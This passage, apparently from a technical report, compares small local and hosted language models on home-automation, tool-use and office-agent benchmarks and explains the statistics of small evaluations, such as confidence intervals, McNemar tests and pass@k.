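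Grading depends on the call site. The call that sorts requests must produce a label that exactly matches the answer key, as must the call that classifies questions about automations or changes to them. A device-control answer must contain all the expected actions and no others. A plan must use permitted components and the correct identifiers. Code must compile and define the required functions, but the grader does not run it, so a program that does the wrong thing could still pass.

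| Model | Device control (116 cases) | Planning (50) | Code-writing (50) | Sorting (36) | Automation requests (28) | All (280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 50.0% | 71.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 78.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% | 52.0% | 38.0% | 91.7% | 92.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B (about 2B) | 56.0% | 46.0% | 34.0% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
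| Gemma 4 E4B (about 4B) | 81.9% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 91.7% | 96.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.7% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.8% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 91.7% | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 93.1% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 80.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 99.1% | 84.0% | 100.0% | 94.4% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

All seven local models were quantised to four bits per parameter. Google trained the Gemma versions to tolerate this, but the Qwen models were quantised only after training, so quantisation may explain part of the gap between the two families.

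No model leads at every site. Claude Haiku 4.5 is better than any local model at writing code but sorts requests less accurately than five of the seven. Gemma 4 26B beats Claude Sonnet 5 at planning, where half of Sonnet's eight errors were plans for automations that the building could not support. At device control, Qwen3.5 4B scored 50.9% and the smaller Qwen3.5 2B scored 62.1%. The 4B model answered 56 of the 77 feasible requests with an empty list, although it got 20 of the other 21 right. (The 33.6% of Qwen3.5 0.8B means even less, because that model returned an empty list every time.)

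The most relevant row for someone with an ordinary laptop is Gemma 4 E4B, the best model under 10 billion parameters. It matched the 26-billion-parameter version on both kinds of label and on code, but fell behind on device control and especially on planning, where it got half the cases wrong. It was good enough to sort requests but far too unreliable to plan, which an operator could not tell from its overall score of 78.6%.

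Kasnesis and colleagues conclude that the best local model falls behind the hosted ones only at writing code. They compared Gemma 4 26B with each hosted model case by case. Sonnet 5 solved ten coding cases that Gemma failed, and Gemma solved none that Sonnet failed (p = 0.002). Haiku 4.5 solved eight that Gemma failed, and Gemma solved one that Haiku failed (p = 0.039), although they write in the text that every differing case favoured the hosted model. The differences at the other four sites could be due to chance, but this does not prove that the models are equally good. At one of those sites, device control, all five differing cases favoured Sonnet.

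The gap to Haiku is also less certain than the paper suggests, because Gemma 4 26B is the best local model overall but Gemma 4 12B is better at code. Gemma 4 12B solved 42 of the 50 coding cases and Haiku solved 47. That difference could not be significant at the usual 5% level in the same test, whichever cases each model solved. The gap to Sonnet, which solved all 50, is significant for both Gemma models.

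Kasnesis and colleagues also used the test of a single call site to see what kind of code went wrong. They grouped the cases by the part of Wactorz's programming interface each needed. Gemma 4 26B made no errors on work that resembles ordinary Python, such as storing a value, and lost most of its points on functions with rules specific to Wactorz. For example, the function that collects a sensor's readings over a period must be called without the keyword "await", although many of the functions around it require it. The heater request needs this function for its five-minute average. The 26B model got two of four such cases right, and the 12B model got all four. Each group has only three to seven cases, which is too few to rank the models, but the operator can use the results to decide where to add test cases.

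### What a mixture of models costs

Wactorz has a configuration setting for the model used at each call site. Kasnesis and colleagues used the results of the individual calls to calculate the accuracy and price of six assignments of models to call sites.

| Assignment | Correct | API cost for 280 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 everywhere | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, best local model elsewhere | 93.9% | $2.15 |
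| Haiku 4.5 for planning and code, best local model elsewhere | 92.5% | $0.56 |
| Best local model at each site | 91.8% | $0 |
| Gemma 4 26B everywhere | 90.7% | $0 |
| Haiku 4.5 everywhere | 89.6% | $3.06 |

The second assignment saves 82% and gets four fewer of the 280 cases right, a drop of 1.4 percentage points. Most of the saving comes from device control, which made up 81% of the hosted bill because its prompt includes a long device list. A 12-billion-parameter model could handle that call. Code-writing, the hardest call, made up only 3.5% of the cost with Sonnet.

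An even cheaper mixture, which Kasnesis and colleagues do not list, can be worked out from the same figures. They send both planning and code-writing to the hosted model, Sonnet, but Gemma 4 26B was slightly better at planning. If Gemma did the planning and Sonnet wrote only the code, the system would get 265 of the 280 cases right (94.6%) for $0.42.

Small differences between these assignments deserve little weight. Kasnesis and colleagues picked the best local model for each site after seeing the results, then scored the combination on the same cases, which favours the combination. Even so, the combination answered only three more cases correctly than Gemma 4 26B alone. For most operators, that gain would hardly justify keeping four models loaded.

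The zero costs in the table exclude electricity, waiting time and the price of the machine, an NVIDIA DGX Spark with 128 GB of memory. Gemma 4 12B took an average of 14.0 seconds per device-control call on that machine, compared with 3.2 for Sonnet 5, a difference that a user waiting for a light to turn on would notice. The same Gemma model was faster at sorting, taking 0.4 seconds compared with 2.1 for Sonnet. The costs and accuracies also depend on the mix of cases. Device control accounts for 116 of the 280 cases, and another household would make these calls in different proportions.

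Kasnesis and colleagues used unmodified production prompts at only three call sites, although the abstract describes the prompts as unmodified. They condensed the planning and code-writing prompts, which run to several hundred lines in the live system, to about 30 lines each. Small models did worst at these two sites. The full prompts might help them with extra detail or confuse them with extra length, so it is unclear how far these results apply to Wactorz as people use it.

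After looking at the models' outputs, Kasnesis and colleagues also changed three answer keys for sorting and added missing room labels to the planning prompt. Changing keys at that stage is risky because testers tend to look for mistakes where a result surprises them. Here the changes went against the paper's argument for local models, raising the hosted model's score by 0.08 and lowering three local models' scores by 0.03. They published both versions of the keys, so others can repeat the scoring with either.

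### A ladder of tool-use skills

Results for Wactorz are of little help in predicting how well a model will use a travel agency's booking system. AgentFloor, by Karmakar and Chatterjee, is a more general test with 30 tasks in six tiers of five. Each tier adds one demand, starting with plain instructions and ending with long plans under constraints that the model must respect throughout. All tasks use the same eight tools, which search, compare and check records in a small invented database, so a failure at a higher tier is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar tool or a changed website.

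The study tested 16 open models, from 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The open models ran through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and GPT-5 ran through OpenAI's hosted service. Each open model attempted every task 25 times, in five wordings. GPT-5 usually had only nine attempts per task. Including additional experiments on prompts and settings, the study contains 16,542 scored runs. A run passes only if the model gives the right final answer, makes the required tool calls and does nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

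| What the tier requires | Best model under 10 billion parameters | Best model of 14 to 32 billion | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, 92% | Gemma 4 26B, 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | Gemma 4 E4B, 96% | Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 32B, 96% | 98% |
| Feeding one tool's output into another | Ministral 3 8B, 84% | Qwen3 14B, 84% | 82% |
| Choosing the next step from a result | Ministral 3 8B, 56% | Gemma 4 26B, 59% | 51% |
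| Combining several sources that may conflict | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, 36% | Gemma 4 26B, 32% | 42% |
| Long plans under lasting constraints | Ministral 3 8B, 16% | Ministral 3 14B and Qwen3 14B, 4% | 10% |

Small models perform about as well as larger ones at every tier, but the table overstates their performance because it shows only the best of ten models at each tier, and three different models appear in the column. Karmakar and Chatterjee counted a model as good enough only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reached a target. With a target of 80%, a 4-billion-parameter model was sufficient for plain instructions and a 3-billion-parameter model for single tool calls. No open model reached 80% by this standard when one tool's output had to go into another, though Qwen3.5 2B reached 70%. No open model reached 60% at the three hardest tiers.

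This helps an operator first decide which jobs to consider for a small model. The operator can reasonably try one for lookups and single submissions, but should be very sceptical about jobs in which the model must change course after an unexpected result. Cost is another reason to try one. Karmakar and Chatterjee estimate that each passed task cost $0.00098 with Ministral 3 8B on a Mac and $0.0327 with GPT-5, although Ministral passed slightly fewer tasks overall (55.2% against 59.9%). The Mac estimate spreads the cost of the machine over time at 50 cents an hour.

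A model can do better on a higher rung of AgentFloor's ladder than on the rungs below it. Qwen3.5 2B passed 80% of the runs that chain two tools, but only 68% of those with one tool and 44% of those with none. The ladder also orders tasks by how many steps they have and how much those steps depend on each other, and a one-step task can be hard for other reasons. Wactorz's code-writing call takes a single reply and no tools, which would put it near the bottom of the ladder, yet the best local models fell further behind Sonnet on it than on any other call.

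A low score at one tier also does not show why the model failed. Mistral Small 3.2 passed almost all single-tool runs but failed most of the two-tool chains, and Karmakar and Chatterjee suspected that its format for tool calls did not suit the interface. AgentFloor reads calls only from the field that the model's server reserves for them and ignores calls written as ordinary text. Its scores therefore partly measure whether a model works with that interface, and a harness that could read calls from text might have produced a different score.

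Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 both failed at least nine times out of ten at the hardest tier, where the tasks take 8 to 12 tool calls and the model has only ten steps. The logs show how they failed, which the pass rates don't, and an operator would need a different remedy for each model. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of runs, called invented tools in 36% and gave up early in the rest. GPT-5 never invented a tool, but it gave up after a few successful calls in 39% of its runs and stopped with at most one call in another 24%.

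### GPT-5 and the keyword matcher

Karmakar and Chatterjee claim that open models outperform GPT-5 at following instructions without tools. On these tasks, Gemma 4 26B passed every run and GPT-5 passed 80%. GPT-5 passed all 36 attempts at four of the five tasks but failed all nine at the other, in which the model had to summarise an incident and mention certain elements. It failed because a keyword matcher checked for those elements and did not recognise the technical terms GPT-5 used to rephrase the source.

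Karmakar and Chatterjee deny that the grader caused this. They argue that Gemma passed the same task every time and that the 3-billion-parameter Granite 4 passed it 84% of the time. But Granite's score for the whole tier is also 84%, with the same confidence interval, so they seem to have quoted the wrong figure. Gemma's success shows that a summary can satisfy the matcher, perhaps by staying close to the source's wording, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5's summaries were incomplete.

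Their description of the failures doesn't fit the test either. They say GPT-5 declined to revise its summary, but this tier allows only one step, so the model had no chance to revise. They also classify most of these failures as early resignation, which they define as quitting after at least two successful tool calls, but this tier has no tools.

A person could settle the matter by reading nine short summaries. Until someone does, the claim that small models are better than GPT-5 at the lowest tier has little support. If all nine summaries were acceptable, GPT-5's score on the 270 runs it shares with Gemma 4 26B would rise from 59.6% to 63.0%, compared with Gemma's 60.0%. The scores would still be close, so the broader finding would hold.

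GPT-5 was also no longer a frontier model when AgentFloor appeared in May 2026. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4, which other researchers tested that month. AgentFloor compares small models with a large model from 2025, so it does not show how far small models trail the best models of 2026 on long plans.

### Whole tasks in a simulated company

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models, including GPT-5.4, on complete office tasks. Its benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with eleven agents in six departments. Each agent can use only the tools of its own role and must message other agents to hand over any other work. Of the 300 tasks, 200 require the agents to change records in business systems, for example by updating an incident ticket and then asking a colleague in human resources to continue. The other 100 require finance, legal or procurement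 specialists to decide whether a request complies with company policy.

Qwen3.5-9B, the only model in the study with a stated size under 10 billion parameters, completed none of the 200 tasks that change records. It did better on approvals, getting 27.5% of the single-stage ones right. The 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, completed 25.6% of the single-stage record tasks and 52.5% of the single-stage approvals. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 61.3% and 78.8% of the same tasks, respectively.

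Qwen3.5-9B's score of zero is explained by its behavior in the logs, where it often requested the list of tools, sometimes read the description of one, and then stopped without doing anything. Approvals require much less tool use, because the specialists only read documents and state a decision. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive hosted model, got further but completed only 1.9% of the single-stage record tasks. It often chose a suitable tool, but the call failed because of a small error, such as writing "work_notes" where the system expected "worknotes". A test of single calls would have caught this kind of mistake at a fraction of the cost.

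Other failures appear only when many calls follow one another. In one approval task, an agent running on MiMo-V2-Flash, a large open model, read the same policy file 500 times, each time with a valid call, until its input exceeded the model's limit of 262,144 tokens. In another task, an agent took the phrase "the former" for the name of an employee, searched for a user called "Former Former" and gave up when it found none. The two later stages never started, so all three were counted as failed because of a single misreading.

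Such chains make whole-task scores hard to interpret. On the record tasks with several stages, GPT-5.4 passed 41.7% of the stages but completed only 5.0% of the tasks. Many of its failures came at the end, when it had to send an email or a message. An operator who saw only the 5.0% completion rate might reject a model that needed help with one kind of call.

The grading adds some uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were also among the models tested, compared the log and the database changes with a reference solution and decided by majority vote whether each agent had done its part. The uncertainty is unlikely to matter for Qwen3.5-9B, since an agent that does nothing leaves the records unchanged.

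The result for executable tasks comes from one open model in one harness, so it doesn't establish that small models in general fail at such work. The same Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42.0% of its attempts at command-line tasks in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, so it can take actions over several steps. EntCollabBench has different tasks and a different interface, in which the model has to look up its tools and then call them in a strict format. An operator whose model scores zero in this way can test the next call separately by giving the model a log in which it has already read the right tool's description. If the model then writes a valid call, the problem is in moving from looking up tools to using them, and a change to the harness may fix it. If it still stops or gets the arguments wrong, the operator probably needs a different model for that call.

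## How many trials are needed and what the numbers mean

Claude Sonnet 5 passed all 50 coding cases in the home-automation test, and Gemma 4 E4B sorted 33 of 36 requests correctly. From tests this small, an operator can estimate only a wide range for how often each model will fail over the next thousand requests. The range is wider still if many of the cases resemble each other.

### What a run of successes proves

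Suppose a model fails at a job with probability *q*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If no failures occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 5.8% after 50 trials and 1.0% after 300. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If failures occur, the same method gives a higher bound.

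| Independent trials | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Sonnet could therefore still fail on one program in 17, despite its perfect coding score. It also acted on none of the 39 requests for devices that the building lacked, which puts the upper bound on its rate of over-action at 7.4%. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 passed all five trials of a planning task after one line was added to its prompt, but it could still fail that task as much as 45% of the time.

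The number of trials depends on the failure rate the operator can tolerate. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. The operator should choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the bound looks good will eventually get a good bound by luck.

### Error bars for a small test

When a test includes both successes and failures, the usual error bar is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 times √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is that rate and *n* is the number of trials. For Sonnet's 50 successes, this formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the formula on simulated tests with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5%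 of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test's own results to see how much the score varies, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Gemma 4 E4B labeled 33 of 36 requests correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 78% to 97%, so the model might misdirect one request in five. It also produced 25 correct plans out of 50, which gives an interval of 37% to 63%. The operator can safely reject this model for planning, but needs to test more cases before trusting it to sort requests.

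*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance for tests with 15 to 100 cases. Arawjo simulated many kinds of test results and also chose the Wilson interval for a single success rate. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 cases. His free software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

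Arawjo also warns against calculating error bars directly from a judge model's scores. The judge may slightly favour one model's style, and adding cases won't remove that bias. For several measures of agreement on five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers commonly call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

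The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of at least 15 cases. The simplest correction is to subtract the judge's score from the human score on each of these cases, average the differences, and add the result to the judge's average for the whole test. The error bar then includes the uncertainty of the correction. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

### New cases and repeated trials

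All these formulas assume independent trials. Fifty attempts at the heater request would show how reliably a model handles that request, but very little about how it handles others. Fifty requests that differ only in device and temperature would be little better.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much such similarity matters by testing Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates. A confidence interval that treats the 100 problems as independent has the same width in both cases. It contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% with ten.

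The design effect, a measure from survey statistics, says how much the variance grows when cases come in groups:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the share of the variation in success that lies between groups. For the mathematics templates *ρ* was about 0.74, so *D* is 7.7 and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding more variants of each template would hardly help, because ten templates cannot give more information than 10/0.74, or about 14, independent problems.

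Some kinds of grouping have a smaller effect. For bug-fixing tasks taken from the same software project, *ρ* was only about 0.037, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. An operator can estimate *ρ* from a pilot or from earlier models' results, then multiply the error bar by √*D*. On the mathematics problems, this correction restored the intervals' coverage to between 93% and 98%. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates reached only 85% coverage with ten templates, because ten groups are too few to estimate reliably how much groups differ. The home-automation cases come from two buildings, so an operator can't use them to estimate how much a third building would change the scores.

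Repeated trials of the same case show how much the result varies when nothing in the setup changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models of 32 to 123 billion parameters on 500 bug-fixing tasks, ten times in each of 12 setups. Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained at temperature 0 because servers batch and parallelise requests differently from run to run, which changes rounding errors. Such an error may change one token early in an attempt, and the agent then takes different steps. A gain of two or three points between single runs may therefore be noise.

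Some tasks vary far more than this. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, and five runs per configuration still left wide intervals. Its tasks are scientific problems, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies, and receive graded scores, so the 54% figure doesn't apply to a call that either passes or fails.

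For a fixed number of trials, the average success rate is most precise if every trial uses a new case. However, writing a case takes a person's time, while repeating one takes only computing time. Operators should therefore write as many distinct cases as possible and repeat each a few times. The repeats also show whether the model fails on particular cases or unpredictably. To calculate the error bar, operators should average the repeats for each case and use the number of cases as the sample size, rather than the number of trials.

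### One success in several attempts, or success every time

A 90% success rate could come from a model that fails one attempt in ten at every task, or from one that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds at the rest. Two measures help distinguish these cases: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If trials are independent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%, in the first case and 90% in the second.

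Testers estimate both measures from *n* trials of a task with *c* successes, where *n* is at least *k*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a model's heater code works in six of ten trials. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten, of which 20 contain only successes and four contain only failures. Pass^3 is therefore 20/120, or 16.7%, and pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%. Cubing the success rate of 0.6 gives 21.6%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. The tester calculates both values for each task, then averages each one over all tasks.

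Raising a test's average success rate to the power *k* is a worse mistake, because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model, solved 34.4% of tasks at the first attempt in one harness. If all tasks were equally hard, it would have solved 0.5% of them in all five attempts and 88% in at least one. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%. Even for a single task, the estimators are valid only if trials do not affect each other, so leftover files or an overloaded machine can make the estimates wrong.

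Suvarna and colleagues at Microsoft Research used pass@k to examine how far repeated attempts can make up for a small model's mistakes. They ran 32 attempts at each of the 100 command-line tasks and the 89 harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The large model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, and uses 40 billion of them per token.

| Model | 100 tasks, one attempt | 100 tasks, 32 attempts | Terminal-Bench 2.1, one attempt | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 32 attempts |
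|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 21.6% | 56.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 62.3% | not given |

On the easier tasks, repeated attempts shrink the gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 from 17.7 points to 8.0. The 17.7-point gap uses a score of 72.8% for GLM-5.2, which may be too low. In a separate comparison of harnesses over three trials, Suvarna and colleagues list 72.8% as GLM-5.2's score in OpenHands and 79.7% as its score in the harness they used for the main experiments. They don't explain why the main result matches the OpenHands score. If 79.7% is the right figure, the gap at one attempt is 24.6 points, and repeated attempts close even more of it.

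The table also shows that, on the easier tasks, Tmax-9B and the original Qwen3.5-9B solve almost the same number at least once, so fine-tuning mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Tmax-9B never solved 16 of the 100 tasks, but 32 failures on a task are still compatible with a success rate of up to 8.9%.

A high pass@32 helps only if something can recognise a correct attempt. If the system picks one of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at random, it succeeds 42.0% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. In the sandbox, a program with hidden tests identifies the successes, but a live system usually has none. Many actions also can't be repeated freely, since a wrong first attempt may already have switched on the wrong heater. Pass@k is the right measure for code that the system can test in isolation before using it, and pass^k suits a job that must work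 every time without a check.

Error bars for pass@k need extra caution. Qiu's correction for similarity between problems worked for single attempts, but for pass@16 with ten templates, the corrected intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

When two models attempt the same cases, only the cases that one passes and the other fails help show which is better. In the home-automation study, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both passed 39 of the 50 coding cases and both failed two. Of the other nine, Gemma passed one and Haiku passed eight. If the models were equally good, each of these nine cases would be like a coin toss. The chance of at most one head in nine tosses is (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.0195. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives the *p*-value for the exact McNemar test, 0.039.

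On device control, Sonnet 5 passed five cases that Gemma failed, and Gemma passed none that Sonnet 5 failed, so *p* = 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. This test needs at least six cases where the models differ to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Kasnesis and colleagues recognise that their test probably had too little power here. They point out that running the same 116 cases again would not help, so only new cases could settle whether the models differ on this task.

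Statisticians also disagree about which version of the test to use. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for small tests because the ordinary one is too cautious. Mid-p subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the ordinary p-value, which gives 0.021 for the coding cases and 0.031 for device control. By this standard, Sonnet is significantly better than Gemma at device control, and the paper's claim that only code-writing separates local from hosted models no longer holds.

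On the other hand, Kasnesis and colleagues ran ten such tests, five call sites with two hosted models each, and more tests mean more chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.005. Then only Sonnet's advantage at coding remains significant (*p* = 0.002). The difference at device control is more useful to an operator as an interval than as a verdict. Arawjo recommends a formula by the statisticians Bonett and Price:

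*d* ± 1.96√((*a* + *b* − *d*²)/(*n* + 2)), with *d* = *a* − *b*.

The operator calculates *a* and *b* by doing the same sum once for each model: add 1 to the number of cases that only that model passed, then divide by *n* + 2. For device control, the interval runs from 8.6 points worse than Sonnet to 0.1 points better. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired results, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to calculate.

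Repeated trials can also make a paired comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions in which averaging over repeated answers reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4% to between 1% and 2%. The reduction is largest when most of the disagreement between two models is random.

### Why no significant difference does not mean equal

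At planning, Gemma 4 26B passed seven cases that Sonnet failed, and Sonnet passed five that Gemma failed (*p* = 0.77). The Bonett–Price interval runs from Gemma being 10 percentage points worse than Sonnet to 18 points better, which is too wide to conclude that the two are equally good.

To show that two models are about equally good, a tester must first decide how large a difference would matter. Karmakar and Chatterjee chose a margin of 10 percentage points before analysing their tool-use results. They tested two hypotheses, that Gemma 4 26B was at least 10 points worse than GPT-5 and that it was at least 10 points better. If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within ±10 points.

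| What the tier requires | Gemma 4 26B minus GPT-5 (95% interval), in points | Equivalent within ±10 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | +20.0 (+8.9 to +33.3) | No, Gemma better |
| One tool call | +2.2 (0.0 to +6.7) | Yes |
| Feeding one tool's output into another | −8.9 (−24.4 to +6.7) | Undecided |
| Choosing the next step from a result | +2.2 (−13.3 to +17.8) | Undecided |
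| Combining several sources | −2.2 (−20.0 to +15.6) | Undecided |
| Long plans under lasting constraints | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) | No, GPT-5 better |
| All tiers | +0.4 (−5.1 to +5.8) | Yes |

Most tiers have 45 pairs of runs, from five tasks in three wordings with three runs each. This is too few to settle the three undecided tiers, and Karmakar and Chatterjee don't claim equivalence there. Judging by the widths of these intervals, a tester would need roughly 240 to 320 independent pairs per tier to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good models are equivalent. The overall difference is close to zero partly because Gemma's lead at the lowest tier offsets its deficit at the highest, so it doesn't show that the models would perform equally well at a particular call site.

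Even these intervals are too narrow for an operator's purposes. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated them by resampling combinations of wording and run, but never whole tasks, so the intervals describe how the models would do on the same five tasks, not on others of the same kind. For example, GPT-5 scored 80% at the lowest tier, and all its failures there were on the task with the disputed keyword matcher. The published interval is 67% to 91%. Resampling the five tasks instead gives 40% to 100%, and even that is rough because there are so few tasks to resample.

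The repeated runs probably added little as well. Each open model's 125 runs per tier consist of 25 different prompts, each run five times at temperature 0. If all five runs of a prompt always gave the same result, every score would be a multiple of 4%, and 85 of the 96 published scores for the open models are. For many models, 125 runs therefore contain little more information than 25. This weakens the finding that a 3-billion-parameter model is good enough for single tool calls at a target of 80%. The 3-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 scored 88%, with a published interval of 82% to 94%. Counting 25 trials instead of 125 gives a Wilson interval of 70% to 96%, which extends below the target.

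The choice of equivalence margin matters as much as the number of cases. On device control, the 90% interval for Gemma 4 26B runs from 0.6 to 7.9 points worse than Sonnet. With a margin of ±10 points, the two models would count as equivalent, although Gemma is probably worse. A ten-point difference may be acceptable for suggesting a playlist but far too large for unlocking a door. The operator should set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much harm an extra failure would do.

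### Measures of reliability beyond the success rate

Two models with the same success rate can differ in how predictably they fail and how much damage they do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability, in four groups borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
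| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in their order, and in time and cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

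For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times, calculates its success rate *p*, and averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. With five runs per task, a task that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, so an agent that never does anything gets a perfect consistency score. Using only five runs also tends to inflate the score. A task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero. The measure is useful only alongside the success rate, and for jobs that must work every time, pass^k is easier to interpret.

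Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, renamed fields and changed date formats, and reworded each request five times. An operator can easily copy the rewording test, since "turn off the TV" and "switch the telly off" should lead to the same call. But if a model rarely succeeds, a few lucky runs can change the ratio a lot.

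Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 research and reasoning questions and 26 customer-service cases. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Most models handled failing tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording, and none produced very consistent outcomes. The companies' smaller models were often at least as consistent as their larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Part of the reason may be that smaller models fail more tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent. The companies have not published the sizes of these models, so the result is weak evidence about models under 10 billion parameters.

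The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get an excellent average. The number of cases matters most for safety. An agent that broke no rule in the 26 customer-service cases could still break one in up to 10.9% of similar cases.

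## Adjusting prompts, harness and settings from trial results

In the home-automation test, Gemma 4 E4B wrote acceptable code in 40 of 50 cases. Some of the ten failures may come from the prompt, the output format or the harness rather than the model, and the operator can change all three.

To tune the setup, the operator runs the trials, reads the failures and sorts them by cause, then changes the setup to address the most common cause and runs the same cases again. The operator repeats this until further changes stop helping, then runs the final setup on held-out cases that weren't used in tuning. It is best to change one thing at a time. If a new prompt and a new time limit are introduced together and the score stays the same, one may have helped while the other did harm.

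Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-5 label failed attempts at command-line tasks using a fixed list of faults. Small models and the large GLM-5.2 had the same main faults: repeating a step when nothing had changed, disobeying an explicit instruction, and not checking the result thoroughly enough. The small models showed all three more often. A harness can watch for repeated steps and missing checks.

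### One model in four harnesses

Suvarna and colleagues also ran their three models on the same 100 tasks in four harnesses, three times each.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | terminus-2 | vanillux2agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.0% | 40.1% | 43.1% | 25.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 57.7% | 47.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (744B, 8-bit) | 75.8% | 84.2% | 79.7% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5.2 minus Tmax-9B, in points | 18.1 | 37.1 | 24.6 | 23.3 |

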